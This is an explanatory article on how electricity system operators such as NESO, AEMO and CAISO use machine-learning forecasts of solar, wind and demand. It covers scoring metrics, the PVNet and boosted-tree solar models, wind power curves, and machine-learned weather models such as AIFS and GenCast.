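# Control-room reliance on machine-learning forecasts of solar, wind and electricity demand

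## What does a control room use forecasts for?

An electricity system operator keeps a power grid in balance from moment to moment. Britain's is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), called National Grid ESO until October 2024. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) does this job in Australia, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) does it for most of California. All three plan around forecasts of how much electricity people will use and how much the wind and sun will supply. A growing share of those forecasts comes from machine learning, which is software that works out the relation between weather and power from past records instead of following formulas written by an engineer. Control rooms start power stations, buy imports and hold back spare capacity based on the forecasts.

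### Balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so the power a kettle uses has to be supplied at the moment the kettle draws it. As Denholm, Mai and colleagues explain in *Inertia and the Power Grid* (2020), the large conventional generators on a grid all spin in synchrony, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Britain and 60 in the United States. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand, so it shows whether the whole grid is in balance.

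Grid frequency must stay within narrow limits. NESO's *What is frequency?* gives the British requirement as 50 Hz plus or minus 0.5, with a working target of plus or minus 0.2. In most of the United States, according to Denholm and colleagues, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal. Before frequency falls that far, the spinning mass of the generators slows the drop for a few seconds, and power stations adjust their output automatically.

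In addition to these automatic responses, control-room engineers called dispatchers instruct generators, batteries and interconnectors (the cables to neighbouring grids). One dispatcher, Dimple Shastri, described the work during the pandemic in NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*. If the frequency climbs to 50.15 Hz, the engineers for the north and south of Britain each take 150 megawatts (MW) off the system, simultaneously and independently. If that is too little, each takes off another 150 MW.

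But frequency only shows an imbalance that already exists. Correcting it requires plant that is running or nearly ready to run, and whether any is available depends on what people decided hours earlier.

### From the day before to the next five minutes

A large steam-driven power station that has gone cold can take many hours to reach full output, so someone has to decide the day before whether it will be needed in the evening. In Britain, companies make most of these decisions through the market. Around 90% of energy trading takes place ahead of time, according to NESO's *Why do we trade electricity*, between companies that have access to NESO's forecasts, and the control room steps in for the last five per cent or so. A poor national forecast can therefore mislead traders before it affects decisions in the control room.

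CAISO also runs residual unit commitment, which schedules extra power plants when the day-ahead market has scheduled too little generation to meet forecast demand. Amber Motley, then CAISO's director of short-term forecasting, said in a webinar that the inputs include hourly forecasts for each wind and solar farm, which reach four days ahead and are updated at 5:30 and 8:45 on the morning before delivery (Motley 2023, *Advances in the use of wind and solar forecasting*).

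A day-ahead forecast issued at eight in the morning must reach forty hours ahead to cover the whole of the next day. NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) gives lead times nearly that long as one reason NESO's day-ahead scores depend so heavily on the quality of the weather data.

Reserve is capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes a basic amount equal to the largest single source feeding the system, in case that source fails without warning. NESO also holds reserve in case cloud reduces solar output, especially in April, May, September and October, when the weather is least settled. Consumers pay for all reserve, including any that turns out to be unnecessary.

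NESO's energy traders sit outside the control room and can still trade after the day-ahead plan, working 2 to 24 hours before real time. In NESO's *A day in the life of an Energy Trader*, another interview from the pandemic, James Bradley recalled a 15 September when wind was low, cool weather had raised demand for heating, and some power stations were still out of service after a summer of very low demand. Britain was due to export electricity to France, which was short of nuclear power. The forecast had shown the tight margin early enough for the traders to buy the electricity back, though it cost more.

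NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how work passes between teams in the control centre as delivery approaches. The demand forecasting team starts weeks ahead and refines its figures until a day before delivery. The strategy team plans the period from 24 hours to 4 hours ahead, and the energy team takes over for the last four hours and issues the instructions. The energy team's main tool is the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which generators and others set a price for raising or lowering their output in each half-hour.

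In Australia and California, software recalculates the dispatch every five minutes, so short delays in moving data can change which forecast works best. According to Motley, CAISO's market software runs at 13:57 for the interval from 14:05 to 14:10. An outside company's forecast for that run had to use measurements from 13:45 to 13:50, because it took time to send the data out and get the forecast back. In 2018 CAISO began to use its own "persistence" forecast, which starts from the assumption that a farm will keep producing what it produces now. This forecast could use measurements from 13:56. Motley credits it with a 50% improvement in accuracy over the outside providers, which suggests that more elaborate models are not more accurate at every horizon.

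A system operator runs several forecasts side by side. ERCOT, the Texas system operator, has an hourly demand forecast for the next seven days, updated every hour, and a five-minute forecast for the next two hours, updated every five minutes (Billo 2024). AEMO's *Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System* covers periods from five minutes to two years ahead. NESO updates its wind and solar forecasts 24 times a day but its within-day and day-ahead national demand forecast only three times. A nowcast is a forecast for the next few minutes to few hours that relies mainly on live observations.

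### Embedded generation and net demand

Most British solar panels feed local networks instead of the high-voltage transmission system that NESO runs. NESO's *Historic Demand Data 2026* (2026) calls this embedded generation "invisible to NESO" and gives only an estimate of its output, because nobody knows the true figure. Small installations and those behind a customer's meter send no live data, according to NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026). When the sun shines, a street with rooftop panels draws less power from the transmission system, and to the control room this looks like the street is using less electricity.

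Two definitions keep this straight. National Demand is what NESO can meter. It is the sum of metered generation, leaving out what serves power stations' own needs, pumping at storage plants and exports. Underlying demand is what people actually consume, and NESO estimates it by adding embedded generation back in. Put the other way round:

National Demand = underlying demand − embedded generation

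Suppose that people will use 35 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts each) at midday and that the forecast for embedded solar is 12 GW. NESO plans for the transmission system to supply 35 − 12 = 23 GW. If cloud arrives and the panels produce only 10 GW, the transmission system must supply 35 − 10 = 25 GW, which is 2 GW more than planned, even though people are using no more electricity than expected. Bradley gave the same figure, 2 GW, for the capacity of the cable link with France. A solar forecast of 12 GW is realistic. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* records a peak of 14,023 MW on 8 July 2025, when solar met 40% of the country's needs.

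The dispatcher in this example sees the frequency sag and the metered stations working harder than planned. Nothing in those readings separates a bank of cloud from a nation putting its ovens on. If an error is the outturn (what was later measured or estimated) minus the forecast, then:

error in National Demand = error in underlying demand − error in embedded generation

If solar output is 2 GW below forecast and demand is 1 GW above forecast, the control room is 3 GW short. If demand is instead 1 GW below forecast, the shortfall is only 1 GW, which makes the solar forecast look more accurate than it was. The two errors are not independent, because the same weather affects both.

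Net demand generally means electricity use minus wind and solar output, but system operators subtract different things. British National Demand subtracts only embedded generation, so a large offshore wind farm counts among the sources that meet it. CAISO's *Today's Outlook* subtracts wind and solar from system demand, which rooftop panels have already lowered. The Californian figure matters most in the evening. According to CAISO's *Gross & net load peaks*, total demand peaks in the late afternoon, but on hot summer days the critical time can come close to sunset, when solar output is falling and air conditioners are still on.

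### Scoring a forecast

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, whichever direction they went. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that a large miss counts for more. Here are two imaginary solar forecasts over four half-hours:

| Half-hour | Miss of forecast A (MW) | Miss of forecast B (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 650 |
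| 2 | 200 | 650 |
| 3 | 200 | 650 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 650 |
| **MAE** | **650** | **650** |
| **RMSE** | **1,015** | **650** |

Forecasts A and B have the same MAE. A control room that always kept 700 MW in reserve for solar errors would cover the errors in all four half-hours with forecast B, but with forecast A it would be 1,300 MW short in the last one. NESO reported an MAE of 233 MW for the best national solar forecast from its project with Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, a large improvement on the 650 MW of its existing forecast. As with A and B, though, these averages don't show how either forecast did on its worst afternoon.

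A percentage error also depends on what it is divided by. With 20 GW of panels installed, an MAE of 650 MW is 3.25% of capacity, but 6.5% of an actual output of 10 GW. Motley and NESO both divide by capacity, yet both label the result MAPE (mean absolute percentage error), which in most statistics textbooks means dividing by the actual value. Dividing by capacity makes farms of different sizes comparable. It can also hide a growing problem, because if the percentage stays steady as the fleet grows, the dispatcher has to cover a larger error in megawatts. In its *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a draft for consultation, NESO expects errors to grow roughly in proportion to installed wind and solar capacity. For July 2025, NESO (2025) reported a demand error of 584 MW and a wind error of 3.87%, which can't be compared without knowing the wind capacity.

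### Single numbers and ranges

A point forecast is a single number, such as 12 GW, with no indication of its uncertainty. A probabilistic forecast gives a range or a distribution. It might give a middle estimate of 12 GW and a one-in-ten chance of less than 10 GW. The cloudy midday above would then have been an unlikely outcome that the forecast had allowed for. Such a forecast can't be judged on a single day, but over many days output should fall below the one-in-ten level about one time in ten.

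AEMO's practice shows why a control room might want more than one forecast of the same demand. *Load Forecasting* (2023), AEMO's formal procedure for demand forecasts, provides for three levels of demand, with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being exceeded. Generators need definite targets, so AEMO uses the 50% figure to set them in pre-dispatch, its rolling plan for the rest of the current day and the next. It uses both the 50% and 10% figures to calculate reserve for the following week, because the danger there is unusually high demand.

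Operators calculate the width of the range in different ways. In that procedure, AEMO multiplies the middle forecast by scaling factors from past demand and past forecasts, so the range mostly reflects the size of past forecast errors. NESO's newer wind and solar forecasts start from ensembles, in which a weather centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The range widens as the runs diverge, so in principle the control room can use it to identify days when the forecast is more likely to be wrong.

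A range for each half-hour does not show how uncertain the timing of a change is. Forecasters might be certain that wind power will rise by 5 GW tomorrow but not know at what hour, which matters a good deal to a dispatcher. NESO therefore also plans to give its staff a few complete scenarios. Its example for wind has four: the highest peak, the lowest peak, and the earliest and latest times at which the increase passes 5 GW.

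### On a screen, through a person, or straight into software

NESO describes Quartz Solar, the forecast it developed with Open Climate Fix, as "fully integrated into our control room operations". That phrase could describe three quite different arrangements.

A control room may display a forecast only for reference, in which case it affects the grid only if someone reads it and acts. In November 2025, NESO staff could consult energy forecasts from outside companies, but none of these fed into the control centre's systems or the forecasts that NESO publishes. Dashboards also showed the ranges from NESO's weather ensembles, for awareness.

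A forecast may also be an input for a person who issues the official one. That person can catch a model's mistakes but can also introduce new ones. NESO employs operational forecasters, who work with many tools. They issue forecasts and explain them to the control room but do not dispatch anything. At ERCOT, staff choose which of several models becomes the official seven-day demand forecast, and a revision to the market rules that went through its committees in 2020 requires them to explain the choice.

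In the third arrangement, software turns forecasts into instructions without human involvement. AEMO's *Pre-dispatch procedure* lists the demand, wind and solar forecasts among the direct inputs to its scheduling software, and in the five-minute dispatch the wind and solar forecasts help set each large wind or solar farm's target. An error in the forecast becomes an error in the instructions within minutes. Many systems mix the arrangements. At CAISO, the forecasting team selects which company's forecast is "active", or how to blend them, and the forecast then enters the market software automatically.

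Dispatchers remain responsible for balancing supply and demand, but how much they decide for themselves varies. A British dispatcher instructs plant through the Balancing Mechanism and a newer system, the Open Balancing Platform. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* describes plans for software that would assess many possible paths of demand and renewable output, and support or partly automate the dispatcher's choices.

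In Australia, people mostly supervise the demand forecast. AEMO's *Load forecasting in pre-dispatch and STPASA* describes a system that produces a new forecast every half-hour and normally needs no manual intervention. Staff check the results once a day and adjust them if they are unreasonable. An error in the current day's forecast also triggers a review if it stays above a set threshold, 150 MW in New South Wales or 50 MW in South Australia, for two half-hours in a row. A bad forecast can therefore affect the schedule for an hour before that rule requires a review.

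## How does a model learn to forecast solar, wind and demand?

Forecasts of solar, wind and demand start with a weather forecast. Weather centres mostly produce these by numerical weather prediction (NWP), which solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid of points. A second model then converts the predicted sunshine, wind and temperature into megawatts. A machine-learning model learns that conversion from several years of weather data matched with recorded generation or demand. Neural networks can now produce the weather forecast too, usually as a separate model.

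### Inputs, training and live correction

According to Walsh (2024), in *Energy Forecasting*, NESO at the time used weather forecasts from one supplier for more than 250 places, updated every three hours and reaching 14 days ahead in hourly steps. Satellite images add the current position of the clouds, and live meters add current output. The calendar matters mostly for demand. Solar models also need the sun's position, which can be calculated exactly.

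To train a neural network, software runs it on a past case, compares its forecast with what actually happened, and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many cases. Developers then test the finished model on a later period that they kept out of training, because a model can fit its training data closely and still forecast new days badly.

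Estimates of how much solar power Britain generated come from PV_Live, a service run by Sheffield Solar at the University of Sheffield. In 2021, PV_Live used readings from about 1,000 solar systems during the day and improved the estimate overnight with readings from about 25,000, according to Open Climate Fix's *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2021). Open Climate Fix trains on the overnight figures, according to its *What Quartz Solar does*. Walsh puts the error in estimated solar output at plus or minus 10%, or 1.2 GW either way on an afternoon when output is 12 GW. If the estimates are biased, a model trained on them will reproduce the bias and still score well when tested against them.

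Live correction uses the latest miss to adjust the next few hours. In its simplest form:

corrected forecast = forecast + w × (latest outturn − latest forecast)

The weight w on the latest forecast error shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. If solar output at noon is 500 MW below forecast, a weight of 0.8 lowers the 12:30 forecast by 400 MW, and a weight of 0.2 lowers the 15:00 forecast by 100 MW. Alternatively, a model can take recent output as an input and learn the weights during training.

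In 2021, Open Climate Fix measured how much live data improved one of its early models, which forecast regional solar output up to two hours ahead. With weather forecasts alone, the average error was 9.27% of a region's capacity. Adding the last half-hour of readings from individual solar systems cut it to 7.74%. Adding satellite images, projected forward using the clouds' recent motion, cut it to 6.34%.

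### PVNet and the national solar forecast

PVNet is the main model behind Quartz Solar. (PV stands for photovoltaic.) Fulton, Bieker and colleagues, in *Forecasting regional PV power in Great Britain*, a paper for a 2024 workshop, describe a version that forecasts 317 regions from half an hour to eight hours ahead. Each region is the area around a grid supply point, where the transmission system feeds a local network. For each region, the program works like this:

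1. It cuts a square out of each weather map and satellite image, centred on the region. The square from the Met Office's model has 24 by 24 points, 2 km apart, so it is about 48 km across. The regions differ greatly in size, which makes any single window a compromise.
2. A separate convolutional network processes each source. It slides small filters across the maps and through time to pick out patterns, such as the edge of a cloud bank moving east, and condenses them into a list of numbers.
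3. The program joins these lists end to end and adds the sun's height and direction, a code for the region and, in some versions, the region's recent output.
4. A final network turns the joined list into output for each half-hour, as a share of the region's capacity.

The network's outputs include quantiles, such as the level that output should fall below one time in ten. Training produces these by penalising misses unequally. For a quantile q, a forecast f and an outturn y, the penalty is:

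q × (y − f) if y is above f, and (1 − q) × (f − y) if y is below f

With q = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 when the outturn is 1 GW above the forecast and 0.9 when it is 1 GW below. The average penalty is lowest when about a tenth of outturns fall below the forecast. Control-room engineers get a most likely value and the 10th and 90th percentiles, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025).

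Fulton and colleagues delayed their training data to match the delays in live data. The satellite images were an hour old, and each weather forecast became available three hours after its run started. Even so, satellite images alone beat weather forecasts alone for the first 30 minutes, and adding them to the weather forecasts reduced the error out to five hours. Beyond that, the clouds' current position helps little, and accuracy depends on the weather models. Using two weather models gave more accurate results than using one.

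Open Climate Fix has since tried to make satellite images more useful by predicting them up to three hours ahead with its "cloudcasting" model. Its *Meet Cloudcasting* reports that the predicted images improve PVNet's accuracy by 5% two hours ahead, compared with 2.5% from adding the forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF. Open Climate Fix also advertises a 100% improvement, which appears to mean that 5% is twice 2.5%. The settings of a 2025 version, *PVNet2*, include the predicted images and two weather models but switch off both the observed images and the region's recent output. That version therefore has no direct way to correct its forecast when panels produce less than the weather implies.

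Regional forecast errors do not always cancel when the regions are added together. If 317 equal regional errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the national error would be about √317, or 18, times the typical regional error instead of 317 times. Open Climate Fix hoped in 2022 that the errors would cancel in this way, but an experimental successor to PVNet that halved the regional error cut the national error by only about a fifth. Open Climate Fix's *Progress Report* (2022) explains that in some kinds of weather the model was too high or too low in many neighbouring regions at once, so the errors added up.

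Regional forecast ranges can't simply be added to get a national range. Suppose each of 100 regions has a middle forecast of 100 MW and a one-in-ten low of 80 MW, meaning a one-in-ten chance that output falls below 80 MW. Adding the lows gives 8,000 MW, which is the right national low only if all the regions have low output together. If the regions' errors were independent and bell-shaped, the national one-in-ten low would be about 9,800 MW. The actual figure lies between the two and depends on the weather. Open Climate Fix now trains a further model to turn the regional forecasts into a national total with its own range. Its *PVNet summation* reports that this is more accurate than simple addition.

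There is also a separate national model, which uses gradient boosting. This method builds on decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions (is the forecast sunlight above 400 watts per square metre?) and give one number for each final group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain:

new forecast = old forecast + η × new tree

Here η is a small number that limits how much any one tree can change the result. Open Climate Fix's *National XGBoost PV Model* uses 750 trees and an η of 0.01, with a separate set of trees for each hour ahead, up to 36. Before training, the program reduces two terabytes of weather maps to a table of 35,000 rows and 34 columns. This loses the detailed cloud pattern, which matters less for forecasting tomorrow than for forecasting the next hour.

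NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2026) describes a system that uses PVNet for the first six hours, a blend of PVNet and the national model for hours six to eight, and the national model alone after that. If PVNet forecasts 9 GW for seven hours ahead and the national model forecasts 8 GW, a blend with equal weights would give 8.5 GW. Open Climate Fix's *UK PV Forecast Blend* (2023), a code repository last changed in March 2025, has a newer scheme that blends PVNet with a day-ahead version of PVNet and keeps the national boosted model as the last backup. It also excludes any forecast more than six hours old, unless all the forecasts are that old.

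### Wind and the power curve

A wind turbine's power curve gives its output at each wind speed. A typical turbine starts at around 3 metres per second (m/s), reaches full output at around 12 m/s and shuts down at around 25 m/s to prevent damage. Between starting and full output, power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, because faster wind carries more energy per kilogram of air and brings more air through the blades each second. In this range, a 1% error in forecast wind speed therefore becomes an error of about 3% in forecast power.

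For an idealised 10 MW turbine that reaches full output at 12 m/s:

| Forecast wind (m/s) | Actual wind (m/s) | Forecast output (MW) | Actual output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 26 | 10 | 0 |

The same 1 m/s error in wind speed produces a power error of more than a megawatt in the first row and none in the second. Britain had 22.5 GW of operational metered wind in late 2024. If all of it followed this curve in the same wind, the error in the first row would come to 2.8 GW. The error across a real fleet is smaller because the wind differs from place to place.

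The curve also makes it risky to average the weather before converting it to power. If the wind is equally likely to be 6 or 10 m/s, the curve gives 3.0 MW at the average speed of 8 m/s, but the average of the outputs at the two speeds is 3.5 MW. Forecasters using an ensemble should convert each member to power and then average the results.

High-wind cut-out, in the third row, is even harder because a small change in a storm's strength determines whether a farm produces full power or none. NESO was still developing its cut-out forecast in November 2024. It passed the 30th and 70th percentiles of the wind forecast to its balancing system as a minimum and maximum, and it wanted more certainty about shutdowns to avoid what Walsh calls the "cry-wolf" condition.

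Manufacturers measure power curves on turbines in good conditions. A model trained on a farm's own records can correct for turbines that shelter one another, or for a weather model that always forecasts slightly too much wind at that site. But if the farm stopped on windy days because prices were negative, its records show high wind with no output, and a model that doesn't account for prices will attribute the lost output to the wind. NESO plans to forecast separately how much farms could generate in the available wind and how much they will choose to generate. When it moved wind forecasting to its new platform in November 2024, it first reproduced its older method, and a year later it still listed better machine learning among the next improvements.

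### Demand, from similar days to neural networks

The oldest way to forecast demand is to look up demand on similar past days and adjust for what has changed. For a mild, overcast Tuesday in March, a forecaster would start with a few past ones. In 2022, Britain's control room was still using a few similar days to help forecast demand, according to Open Climate Fix.

Regression replaces the search with a formula fitted to all past days. A toy version might start at 30 GW, add 0.4 GW for each degree below 15°C and subtract 3 GW at weekends, which gives 31 GW for a Saturday at 5°C. Aurora, a consultancy, suggested a model of this type for NESO, with temperature and the type of day as inputs. According to NESO's *Peak Demand Forecasting*, the model performed well in the near term, but electric heating and transport, for which Aurora had only small datasets, needed other methods.

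A simple regression applies the same temperature effect at 3 a.m. and 6 p.m. unless an engineer adds a term for the difference. Boosted trees and neural networks can learn such differences from the data. Neural networks can also take in long sequences of past demand, but they usually need more data and are harder to inspect. All of these models use similar inputs. TNEI's *Short-term probabilistic forecasting of GB national net demand*, a worked example from a British energy consultancy, combines weather forecasts with past demand at the same clock hour and a measure of how much it varied over a week. It uses only past figures that would have been available when the forecast was made.

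A model can forecast net demand as a single series, but this will become inaccurate as local generation grows, according to a project summary from the Energy Networks Association. The project instead forecasts underlying demand and local generation separately.

Price is the hardest input to handle. If a forecast of high demand pushes up the price, some customers use less electricity, so the forecast looks too high partly because people acted on it. NESO notes this feedback. A model that leaves out price avoids the feedback but doesn't account for how customers respond to price changes.

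### Why rare days are different

Models are trained to keep their average error low, and rare days barely affect that average. If a forecast is off by an average of 3 GW on one day in a thousand, that day adds 3 MW to the average error over all thousand days. A developer could make the forecast for that day worse and still lower the average error by improving the forecasts for other days.

Testing has the same problem. Fulton and colleagues scored PVNet on 32,000 examples from May 2022 to May 2023 and found its forecast ranges well calibrated. That period included 19 July 2022, when Britain passed 40°C for the first time, but good calibration over a year is almost no evidence of how reliable the ranges were that afternoon.

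**Inputs outside the training range.** Suppose demand rises by 300 MW for each degree above 25°C, and the hottest day in training reached 32°C. At 38°C the true increase is 13 × 300 = 3,900 MW. A boosted-tree model groups 38°C with its hottest training days, so it adds at most 7 × 300 = 2,100 MW and its forecast is at least 1,800 MW too low. A straight-line regression would correctly add 3,900 MW. But if demand stopped rising at 35°C because every air conditioner was already at full power, the true increase would be 3,000 MW and the regression's forecast would be 900 MW too high.

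Unfamiliar inputs can also come from the software. Open Climate Fix found that an early PVNet made poor forecasts at night because its training included no forecasts that started at night. Open Climate Fix also trained the national boosted model on six weather variables, but according to its documentation, the live version was running on only three. Snow depth was one of the missing variables, so on a bright morning after snowfall the model would have had no direct sign that snow might be covering the panels.

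The relation between a model's inputs and its output can change when the equipment or the customers change, even if the weather is familiar. PVNet predicts output as a share of capacity, so its developers can allow for new panels by updating the capacity figure. If the recorded capacity is 20 GW and the panels run at 60%, the forecast is 12 GW. If the true capacity is 22 GW, the panels produce 13.2 GW, and the forecast is 1.2 GW too low even with a perfect weather forecast. British households added more than 19,800 rooftop installations in July 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *UK solar power hits record high over summer 2026* (2026). At an assumed 4 kW each, that is about 80 MW.

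This error may not appear in the solar forecast's accuracy score at all. Sheffield Solar supplies both the capacity figures and the estimate of actual output used to score the forecast, so panels missing from one may be missing from the other. The control room would instead see lower demand than expected on sunny days.

Batteries and flexible customers can change the relation between weather and demand faster. If wind makes power cheap one night and 300,000 electric cars start charging at 7 kilowatts each, demand rises by 2.1 GW. A model trained when windy nights had no effect on demand will miss that rise. Live correction can catch some of it after the charging begins, but retraining helps only once the records include the new behaviour.

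A power forecast can be wrong because the weather forecast it uses is wrong. Suppose a weather front is expected to raise wind output by 2 GW an hour, but it arrives two hours late. By the time it arrives, output is 4 GW below the forecast. Even a model that converted wind speed to power perfectly would make this error, because it would be given the wrong wind speed. Training can correct for a weather model's recurring errors, such as predicting too little low cloud every spring, but not for an error in the timing of a single front.

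Using more than one weather forecast can make a model's predictions more accurate. NESO describes its past reliance on one supplier as "a critical and single source of error" and has begun to use others. In the last phase of its solar project, Open Climate Fix tested PVNet with an ensemble of weather forecasts from ECMWF. NESO reports that average accuracy improved by 5% and large errors fell by up to 12%. Running 50 versions of the forecast took about five seconds for one region, or roughly 25 minutes for the whole country. By January 2026 the method had not entered the live service.

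After a large forecast error, forecasters can separate the weather forecast's share from the power model's by rerunning the power model with measured weather. If the forecast was 12 GW, actual output was 9 GW and the rerun gives 9.5 GW, the weather forecast accounts for 2.5 GW of the error and the power model for the other 0.5 GW.

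## What do machine-learned weather models change?

Most electricity forecasts still rely on numerical weather prediction. Since 2022, technology companies and weather centres have trained neural networks to forecast the weather itself across the globe, often 10 or 15 days ahead. These machine-learned models run much faster than numerical models and now beat them on many average scores. But electricity forecasters also need details that those averages leave out, such as the wind at turbine hub height and the hour a front arrives.

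### Stepping the weather forward

The models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a single physical model to give a complete and consistent series of weather maps. Most of the global ones use ERA5, the reanalysis from the European weather centre, ECMWF.

ECMWF's own learned model is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). As ECMWF describes it, an encoder compresses the current weather into a simpler form, a processor works out how that form changes over time, and a decoder turns the result back into maps. Each pass advances the forecast by six hours. The model then uses its output as the starting point for the next pass (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). A 15-day forecast takes 60 passes, and an error in the first carries into the other 59.

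ECMWF trains the current ensemble version in two phases. The first runs for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. The second, called fine-tuning, runs for 7,900 steps on more recent analyses, which are ECMWF's best estimates of the weather when a forecast starts. The trained model produces a forecast ten times faster than ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to Kocsis and Baran (2026) in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*.

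AIFS still depends on the physical model because each forecast starts from an IFS analysis, so a change to the IFS can make AIFS forecasts worse. Before the IFS was upgraded in May 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) tested several learned models on the new analyses over a two-month trial period. The IFS improved, and Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as before, but GraphCast, Aurora and the existing AIFS got worse. Those three had been fine-tuned, which improves forecasts but ties a model more closely to one version of the analyses. ECMWF retrained AIFS on prototype data from the new system and stopped running the outside models.

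| Model | Developer | Output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single, version 2 | ECMWF | One forecast | Operational since 12 May 2026 |
| AIFS ENS, version 2 | ECMWF | 51 forecasts | Operational since 12 May 2026 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | One forecast | ECMWF stopped running it in May 2026 |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | An ensemble | Available as WeatherNext Gen, beside the newer WeatherNext 2 |
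| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | One forecast | ECMWF stopped running it in May 2026 |
| Aurora | Microsoft | One forecast | ECMWF stopped running it in May 2026 |

Anyone can still run the four discontinued models using ECMWF's open data. National weather services now also issue their own, including AICON in Germany, GEML in Canada, and AIGFS and AIGEFS in the United States. An electricity forecaster who uses any of these as an input has to watch for upgrades to both the learned model and the physical system that supplies its starting point.

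### Why training on average error smooths the weather

Suppose that three days from now a front will reach a wind farm either at noon or at 6 p.m., with equal probability, and raise the wind from 6 to 12 m/s. A model that gives a single forecast has to choose one wind speed for the afternoon. If its training minimises the mean squared error, the best choice is 9 m/s:

½ × (9 − 6)² + ½ × (9 − 12)² = 9

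If the wind is equally likely to be 6 or 12 m/s, forecasting either speed gives an average squared error of 18, while forecasting 9 m/s gives 9. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore pushes it towards 9 m/s, a speed that occurs in neither case. GraphCast and AIFS Single were both trained this way. Training on absolute error favours the median instead, which also tends to leave out the extremes.

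Here is the same afternoon for the idealised 10 MW turbine of the previous section:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front arrives at noon | 6 m/s, 1.3 MW | 12 m/s, 10 MW | 12 m/s, 10 MW |
| Front arrives at 6 p.m. | 6 m/s, 1.3 MW | 6 m/s, 1.3 MW | 12 m/s, 10 MW |
| Averaged forecast | 6 m/s, 1.3 MW | 9 m/s, 4.2 MW | 12 m/s, 10 MW |

No matter when the front arrives, output jumps by almost 9 MW at once. The averaged forecast instead shows two smaller rises, of about 3 and 6 MW. A dispatcher who planned for those rises would have too little fast-responding plant ready for the actual jump.

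Smoothing can also hide a storm shutdown. If the wind is equally likely to reach 20 or 28 m/s, the averaged forecast is 24 m/s, just under the 25 m/s at which the turbine stops. The power forecast is then 10 MW, although there is an even chance that the turbine will produce nothing.

ECMWF's *Severe storms in the age of machine learning*, which examined forecasts of storms Amy and Éowyn, found this smoothing in the forecasts of Amy. AIFS Single placed the fronts correctly but lacked the fine-scale sharpness of the analysis. That fits earlier evaluations, which found smoother gradients and lower wind extremes in single-forecast models trained on squared error or a similar measure. Training on squared error also distorts the model's distribution of cloud cover, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). When clear and overcast skies are equally likely,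 a forecast of half cover has the smallest expected squared error, even though half cover is unlikely to occur.

Researchers can measure the loss of detail by splitting a forecast map into waves of different lengths and comparing the energy at each length with that in the analysis. *WP-MIP* (2026), an international comparison of weather models, did this for ten-day forecasts of high-altitude winds. The China Meteorological Administration's learned model had lost significant energy even in waves about 8,000 km long, far larger than any single storm.

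### Ensembles that keep the sharp edges

A generative ensemble produces many forecasts, each meant to be a realistic version of the coming weather. In the example, about half would have the front arrive at noon and half at 6 p.m., and all would show the full jump.

GenCast generates weather forecasts by diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the two most recent states of the weather, until a plausible next state remains. Starting from different noise produces a different forecast.

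WeatherNext 2 and the first version of AIFS ENS learned from a score for the whole ensemble, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble it can be written as:

CRPS = average distance from members to outturn − ½ × average distance between members

A lower score is better. Suppose the wind speed turns out to be either 6 or 12 m/s. If half of a large ensemble forecasts 6 m/s and half forecasts 12, the members are on average 3 m/s from the outturn and about 3 m/s from each other, so the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If every member forecasts 9 m/s, the score is 3 − 0 = 3. The second term, half the average difference between members, improves the score when the ensemble keeps both possibilities. For AIFS ENS version 2, ECMWF replaced this score with one that works at several spatial scales.

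In the study of storm Amy, a forecast from AIFS ENS kept more fine detail than one from AIFS Single. Forecasters can still lose this detail if they average the ensemble members before converting wind to power. Magnusson, summing up ECMWF's evaluations, says both versions of AIFS capture extremes but miss the magnitude of some types.

### What electricity forecasters need from the models

The early learned models predicted few of the quantities that matter most for electricity. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation over South Asia, lists near-surface wind at 10 metres among the outputs of GraphCast and GenCast. The hub of a large modern turbine is around 100 metres up. A forecaster can scale the 10-metre wind to hub height, but the ratio between the wind speeds at the two heights changes with the time of day and the stability of the air.

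ECMWF has filled much of this gap. In 2025 it added solar radiation and 100-metre wind to AIFS Single, describing them as useful for energy forecasting and pricing. AIFS ENS version 2 supplies both, along with low, medium and high cloud and the fraction of ground under snow. Having wind at two heights helps even when neither matches the turbine's hub height. *Multi-site Learning for Forecasting Day-Ahead Wind-Power Production for Onshore Wind Farms* (2026), a study of British wind farms, found that using both 10-metre and 100-metre wind improved accuracy, probably because hub heights differ and are often unknown.

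The models' long time steps are a harder problem. AIFS forecasts in six-hour steps and GenCast in twelve-hour steps, while NESO plans in half-hours. On a winter day in Britain, most of the solar output can fall within a single six-hour step, and a total for that step does not show whether the sun came out in the morning or the afternoon.

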